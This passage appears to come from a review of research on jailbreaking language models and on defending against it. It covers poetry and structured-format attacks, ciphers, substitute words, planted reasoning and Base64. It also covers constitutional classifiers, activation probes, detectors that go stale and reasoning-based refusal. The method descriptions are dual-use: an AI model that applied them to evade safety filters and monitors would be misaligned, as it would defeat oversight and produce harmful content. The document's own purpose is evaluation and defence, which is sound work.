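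All nine models in the disclosure produced prohibited content on the one topic tested, the manufacture of an illegal drug. Mistral Large scored highest, at 91, followed by Grok 2 at 86. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Mistral model scored 82, and GPT-4o mini scored 73. Claude 3 Opus, Command R and o1-preview scored lowest, at 64.

Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion* that 0DIN scores an output from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. The disclosure appears to use the same scale. If it does, GPT-4o's 82 means that an answer contained most of the content the scorer checks for, not that the attack worked 82% of the time.

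0DIN attributes the result to the key-value structure and mentions no role-play, which makes this disclosure somewhat better evidence about format than Policy Puppetry. But it includes no comparison with the same request written as an ordinary sentence, so some of these models might have given part of the answer anyway. It also covers only one topic, so it can't show whether the structure works on others.

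### The same requests in prose and in verse

Such a comparison does exist for poetry. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers, all of which they name. Only one of their two experiments has a control.

In the experiment without a control, the researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each describing a harmful subject through metaphor and ending with an explicit instruction. On average, 62% of the models' answers were harmful, ranging from 0% for GPT-5-nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers report no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it is unclear how much of the 62% is due to the verse. They also call the poems their "top 20", which suggests they chose them from a larger set.

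The controlled experiment used 1,200 English prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of harm. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each prompt as a poem, following fixed instructions and using five of the handwritten poems as style examples. Every model then received each prompt once in prose and once in verse. The table's figures for handwritten poems are averages over each developer's models.

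| Developer | AILuminate in prose | AILuminate in verse | Handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% |

The overall rise of 35 points is far too large to be due to chance, and the ASR rose in all 12 categories, by 25 points for sexual content and 45 for privacy. But "universal" is an exaggeration, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the prose prompts and only 0.6% of the poems. Some figures in the running text are also unreliable. The text puts Claude's ASR on the handwritten poems at 45% to 55%, but in the table of results the Claude models range from 10% to 45%.

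### What changed besides the verse

Metre and line breaks are format, but metaphor also changes the words, and may hide the subject of a request from a filter or the model. The instructions for rewriting allowed imagery, metaphor or rhythm, so the converted prompts probably mix all three. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the element that weakens refusal. Testing the original words in rhyme without metaphor, and the metaphors in plain prose, would help separate the effects.

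The poems may also ask for something slightly different from the originals. The researchers checked that each poem stayed in the same category of harm and discarded fewer than 1%. This check is loose because requests for a working method and for a vague description can belong to the same category. Rewording a single sentence already raises this problem, and turning it into a poem changes much more.

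Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. People labelled 600 of about 60,000 answers, and the researchers report strong agreement between these labels and the judges' verdicts but give no figure for it. Automated judges can have high error rates. The one in the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate, has a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% and a false-safe rate of 17.1%.

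False alarms by the judges in the verse study probably account for only part of the rise in unsafe answers. The judges marked only 8% of the answers to prose prompts as unsafe, so they can't have wrongly flagged much more than 8% of the harmless ones. For false alarms alone to raise the figure to 43% for poems, the judges would have had to make about five times as many. Answers to poems may well be harder to judge, especially if they are figurative themselves, but errors on that scale seem unlikely.

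Bisconti and colleagues say their rates of unsafe answers are probably a lower bound because they judged conservatively. Their rules don't support this, since they counted an answer as unsafe if it engaged compliantly with a harmful request, even if it contained no usable instructions.

### Why some developers' models resisted

The researchers suggest that refusal training doesn't extend to styles far from ordinary prose, which is mismatched generalisation. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up that describes the original as a preprint awaiting peer review, makes the same connection. The result also fits the findings of Xiao's group on requests for Shakespearean English, although in that work the style was used in the answer rather than the question.

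If mismatched generalisation is the cause, models too weak to understand a poem should comply less. Bisconti and colleagues say that smaller models consistently refused more than larger ones from the same developer, but in their results size doesn't reliably predict compliance within a family. The claim holds for the GPT-5 family, where GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 6.1% of the converted poems, GPT-5-mini to 3.7% and GPT-5-nano to 1.5%. In other families, the smaller model complied more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 23% of the poems, compared with 9% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-32B complied with 69%, compared with 55% for Qwen3-Max.

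A model's developer predicts the attack's success rate much better, but the rates alone don't show why. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on refusals in a greater variety of styles, or they may run better filters. The researchers used each provider's default settings and saw only the final answers, so a refusal by the model and a block by a filter would often look alike. The low success rates against GPT-5 and Claude are therefore weak evidence that the models themselves recognise harm in a poem.

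### Whether the failures persist

All three disclosures document failures in commercial models by a particular date, which is useful to a developer that believed its safeguards worked. They can't show whether those failures persist. A company may replace a model, retrain it or change a filter, and it needn't tell the person who reported the problem. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers. He wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* in August 2026 that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act.

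FAR.AI's tests offer some evidence on whether published techniques keep working. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, used a program to combine them, and ran 1,500 of the resulting attacks on each of four models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

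Some models evidently remain vulnerable to known techniques long after those techniques are published, though developers can defend against many of them. But the totals cover combinations of techniques, so they don't show whether a policy file or a poem alone still works. The threshold is also so high that an attack that succeeded on half of the requests in an area would not have counted, and the two models with no universal jailbreaks could still be vulnerable to such an attack.

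Text that resembles software was still a concern at the end of 2026. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the testing company Gray Swan, warns that attackers use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. In Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. These rates are for prompt injection in general, not code-like text alone.

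### The jailbreak tax

A model that stops refusing may still give a bad answer. Measuring how bad is hard, because checking instructions for a weapon would require experts and could itself be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as maths and biology, where the right answers are known. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and counted how many answers were correct. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

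Eight jailbreaks tested on five sets of questions consistently reduced model performance. Every jailbreak overcame the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. If that is a relative loss, a model that normally solves 90 problems out of 100 would solve about 7 after the worst jailbreak. An attack success rate based only on refusals would count all 100 answers as successes.

The method's obvious weakness is that a refusal newly trained into a model for maths may differ from one that a developer has built up over several stages of training. Answers about weapons may also lose more or less quality than answers about algebra. Still, the worst losses are large enough to cast doubt on any disclosure that doesn't check the quality of the answers.

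The jailbreaks in all three disclosures could lower the quality of the model's answers in this way. Policy Puppetry makes the model write in character and handle disguised spelling while it answers, and a poem may lead it to answer in metaphors. 0DIN's scores come closest to measuring quality, but an answer can contain a lot of prohibited material and still get the crucial step wrong. The experiment with Python grammars avoided this problem because it included a separate check of whether the code worked as the attacker had asked.

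### Grading severity

Developers have begun to grade jailbreaks by consequence as well as success rate, because jailbreaks differ so much in what they give an attacker. A 2026 dispute showed why this might be useful. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards by presenting a security exercise as a request to fix code. The US government restricted exports of the model, and users lost access for three weeks. Yet less capable models, including one with open weights, could find the same security holes.

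When the model returned in July, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. It adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

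The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a similar framework in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* lists the framework's four factors, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that each is scored from 0 to 3.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About what the model could do without safeguards |
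| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Requires large sums, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, and the two measures of ease make up its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together determine a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. The baseline shifts as ordinary tools improve, so a jailbreak's score can fall over time even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. A score of zero means that developers should handle the jailbreak through their usual policies and security ratings, not that it is harmless. Version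 1.0 covers only cybersecurity, and the Forum advised against relying on it during the comment period, which ran until 21 December 2026.

0DIN grades jailbreaks quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula in which each term runs from 0 to 1:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average amount of prohibited content)

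In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 if it affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and yields 80% of the prohibited content. The formula gives higher scores to techniques that work widely, but it has no term for whether the attacker could have found the same content elsewhere. A widely effective jailbreak that produces only public information could therefore rank high under 0DIN's system and low under the Forum's.

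Format mostly affects the Forum's scores for how easy a jailbreak is to discover and deploy. Policy Puppetry would score 3 for discovery because HiddenLayer published working prompts, and its reusable template makes it easy to deploy. Its capability gain is unknown because HiddenLayer didn't compare the answers with what an attacker could get elsewhere. The verse study didn't make this comparison either. Its six handwritten poems about cyberattacks had an average attack success rate of 78%, but measuring their capability gain would require running the resulting code and comparing it with the tools attackers already have.

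## Filters and training meant to work whatever the format

Varied safety data, structured queries and schema screening each protect against formats that someone thought of in advance. Developers have tried two main ways to defend against new formats as well: filters trained on a very wide range of formats, and models that reason about a request before answering it.

Anthropic's filters are among the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on the vast majority of requests in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to do serious harm.

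### From written rules to training examples

The process starts with a constitution, a list of rules in plain English about what the filters should block and allow. In an example from Anthropic's post announcing the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model with no refusal training writes requests that cover the categories in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software then translates the examples, paraphrases them, changes the system prompt or applies known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. These changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so a harmful example keeps its label in every form. For the first version of the filters, a model also invented new attacks, including very long prompts and conversations with several turns.

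A filter trained on the same content in many formats, all with the same label, is less likely to rely on any one format. Varied safety data works the same way, but here the examples train a separate filter, which Anthropic can update without retraining Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of rewriting generally made the filters better at catching attacks.

The harmless rules also matter, since without them a filter could do well in training by flagging all chemistry. Adding examples based on these rules improved robustness by more than 40%, because the filter could catch more attacks without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

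Sharma and colleagues turned to filters partly because of preliminary experiments in which they trained the model itself on successful attacks. The model's refusals did not carry over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

### Screening the prompt and the answer

The 2025 system has two filters, both fine-tuned language models. The input filter reads the whole prompt. The output filter reads the answer as Claude writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

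In use, one high score is enough to end an answer, so the filter should learn from the highest score so far. But only one token per answer would then contribute to the learning, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore blended two scores:

estimate at token t = (1 − ω) × score at t + ω × highest score up to t

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so every token contributes at the start and only the highest score counts by the end.

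The output filter should make the system much less sensitive to the format of a request. A poem or a long run of examples disguises the prompt, but not the usable instructions the attacker wants in the answer. To hide the answer as well, the attacker has to get the model to write it in code. The input filter therefore blocks any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a private language, regardless of the message's content. This rule is itself based on format, so it will probably also block someone who just wants to practise ciphers.

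### What attackers achieved

To test a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated judge compared each answer with a list of technical details that an unguarded model would typically give, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's.

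None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level. When answers had to be fully as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the judge, either by rewording a question until it looked harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points through their length. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful methods.

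However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks that much will also block most attacks, so this result is weak evidence of how well a usable product would stop them.

A later version, limited to chemical weapons, is better evidence. In an automated test that included kinds of attack left out of training, the filters reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. The researchers had chosen the filters' thresholds partly by how many attacks in their own collection the filters caught, so attackers with new ideas would probably do somewhat better.

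In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless words used in place of dangerous ones, so the filters could still miss harmful content disguised in an answer. Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack because a judge told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough and the company left the filters unchanged all week.

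Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to counting only universal jailbreaks. He argued that an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The results from the first test support his argument, since more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Whether that matters in practice depends on how many of the questions an attacker needs answered.

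### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers were exploiting the separation between the input and output filters. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the input filter missed it. Others got the model to answer in innocent-looking substitute words, which the output filter missed because it checked the answer without the prompt.

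These disguises also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the two separate filters. To reduce this, they put a smaller filter in front of it. The small filter can raise many false alarms without much harm, because an alarm only sends the exchange to the larger filter.

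In the final version, a probe on Claude's own activations replaces the small filter. Claude computes these activations anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing. Training the probe was harder, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same 100 words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on those words, although they are harmless in both. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave more weight to errors where the average was high:

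weight at token t ∝ exp(average score at t / τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. This weighting penalizes the probe only lightly for treating a shared opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

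The combination worked better than either part alone on a collection of past attacks, apparently because the two make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal states are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, but Leong and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks on Llama 3 weakened an internal signal of harm, so attacks can still affect probes.

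The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Cost of the filters (separate filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
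| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic says the final system needs about 1% of the computing used to run the model.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the rate for separate filters, attackers would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities occur independently, they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the target questions and rewards changed partway through. The attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak.

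Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. They thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and FAR.AI for testing various versions, but don't say who found these jailbreaks. A reward programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a better-equipped attacker would also fail.

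### Who gets refused by mistake

The new system refuses 0.05% of the time, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own build of the separate filters on production traffic. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87% from the original system, but this overstates the improvement because it compares 0.05% with 0.38%, which was an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. The new system also refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

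A rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 requests, which most people would never notice, though chemists are more likely to. The 2025 filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes may have come from the filters' limited ability in chemistry. Size alone doesn't prevent such mistakes in the new system, though. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

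The subjects a filter covers also affect how many harmless requests it refuses. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the filters refused about 1.7% of production traffic. A developer who wanted to filter fraud, harassment and drug manufacture as well would have to draw many more boundaries, each with harmless requests close to it.

Even so, a filter's false refusals are easier to control than those caused by retraining the main model, because the developer can raise the filter's threshold the same day. Undoing the needless refusals that Park and colleagues' fine-tuning caused would mean training the model again.

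### How detectors go out of date

Like the model it protects, a filter learns from examples, so it can pick up the same kind of spurious correlation. For example, some filters treat an answer as safe because it opens with a refusal. Training on many formats makes such shortcuts less reliable, but a filter can still fail on a format unlike any in its training examples.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a small language model on the first month's prompts to tell them apart. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

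Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it as if those labels were correct. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as one retrained on human labels. The detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

This works only if the detector is accurate to begin with, because retraining on its own labels teaches it to miss any new attacks it mislabels. When the researchers gave it one week of human labels instead of a month and allowed 1% false alarms, retraining made it slightly worse than not retraining (97.5% against 98.0%).

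The high detection rates are also partly due to the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 templates on a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers sampled the templates by popularity and put a different harmful request into each copy, so many templates appeared repeatedly and the detector could do well by recognising their wording. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, although anyone whose prompt gets blocked has a reason to change it.

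The retrained detector generalized poorly to kinds of attack absent from its training data. The researchers generated two such kinds by computer. Among prompts that got a harmful answer from the target model, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests what an attack does, whatever it looks like. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. It then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor counts the prompt as a jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks.

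The monitor acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The researchers therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts, who can add new attacks to the detector's training data.

Even the better false positive rate of 0.1% can mean that many of the flagged prompts are harmless, because jailbreaks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak. Out of a million prompts, the retrained detector would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks but also flag 999 harmless prompts, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

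### Reasoning about the request first

Another approach is to train the model to consider whether it should answer. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. Developers show a model the written safety policy for a type of request and have it reason about how the policy applies before it answers. A second model picks out the good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can read the policy.

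Reasoning about a request before answering should make a model's refusals depend less on format. A model that reasons this way tends to restate the request in plain words, and a poem, a questionnaire and a command for the same thing might all lead to the same restatement. Refusal training would then have to cover that restatement instead of every possible format.

After the restatement, the model still has to make the right decision. OpenAI's o1 sometimes recognised the possible harm in a past-tense question and answered anyway. Reasoning also can't add a refusal to an answer whose schema has no place for one.

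In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning in general, though not deliberative alignment by itself. They compared 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, using five sets of harmful requests and 56 published jailbreak techniques. They also added text imitating the start of a model's reasoning, either at the end of the prompt or in the space reserved for the answer. They ran a safety classifier nine times on every response and used the majority verdict.

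The three safest models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, all of which reason before answering. The weakest families were Seed-OSS, the older Mistral models and the models DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model's reasoning. Larger models were no safer in general, and in most families they were more vulnerable.

The ranking doesn't show that reasoning made the top models safe, because their developers also used different data and training methods. Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning mode, was in the top five. Some models can answer with or without reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives ASRs on SORRY-Bench for four such models, before the researchers added any imitation reasoning.

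| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, final answer only | Reasoning on, reasoning or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7% | 13% | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 15% | 9% | 12% |

Reasoning made GLM-4.5-Air safer but made the three Qwen models less safe. Li and colleagues use the last column, which counts a response as unsafe if the reasoning contains harmful content, even when the final answer refuses. This scoring rule is reasonable if users can read the reasoning, but it makes the effect on the Qwen models look worse. It explains only part of the increase, because Qwen3-32B also gave nearly twice as many harmful final answers with reasoning on.

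Reasoning was a better defense when the attacker wrote the start of the response. The strongest version of this attack raised the average attack success rate by 41 points with reasoning off and 35 with it on. For gpt-oss-120b, it succeeded on 35% of AdvBench requests with reasoning off and on none with it on. In some cases the model began by following the planted text, then reconsidered and refused. A model that answers immediately has less chance to reconsider.

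Training a model to reason can also weaken its refusals if the training data isn't chosen with safety in mind. After Llama 3.1 70B was trained on R1's reasoning, attacks that put imitation reasoning at the end of the prompt had a success rate of 59% on AdvBench, up from 8%.

Unusual formats remained a problem even for the models at the top of the ranking. Attacks involving Base64, the encoding that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 in 2023, made Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking about four times as likely to give a harmful response. Two attacks that combined Base64 with other techniques had a similar effect on gpt-oss-20b with reasoning on. This suggests that reasoning does not always reduce a request to its plain meaning, because the encoding should otherwise have made little difference.

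The safest model in the comparison, gpt-oss-20b, failed badly when Ye and colleagues imitated its reasoning in the user's message. Li's group also put imitation reasoning at the end of the prompt, but this raised attack success rates by only 3 to 5 points on average. Li's group used the same generic wording for every model, so a closer imitation of a particular model's style may explain much of the difference. A good score against 56 published techniques is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attack designed specifically for it.

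Li and colleagues also tested eight commercial models or interfaces with planted reasoning. On AdvBench, the ASR rose from 2% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 1% to 84% for Gemini 3 Flash. It rose from 2% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. The interfaces handle planted reasoning differently, and a provider's filters may have contributed, so these rates describe the whole service and can't be attributed to the model's reasoning. The rates cover only harmful requests, so a service that refused every request would score 0%. Choosing between these defences also requires knowing how many harmless requests each one refuses.
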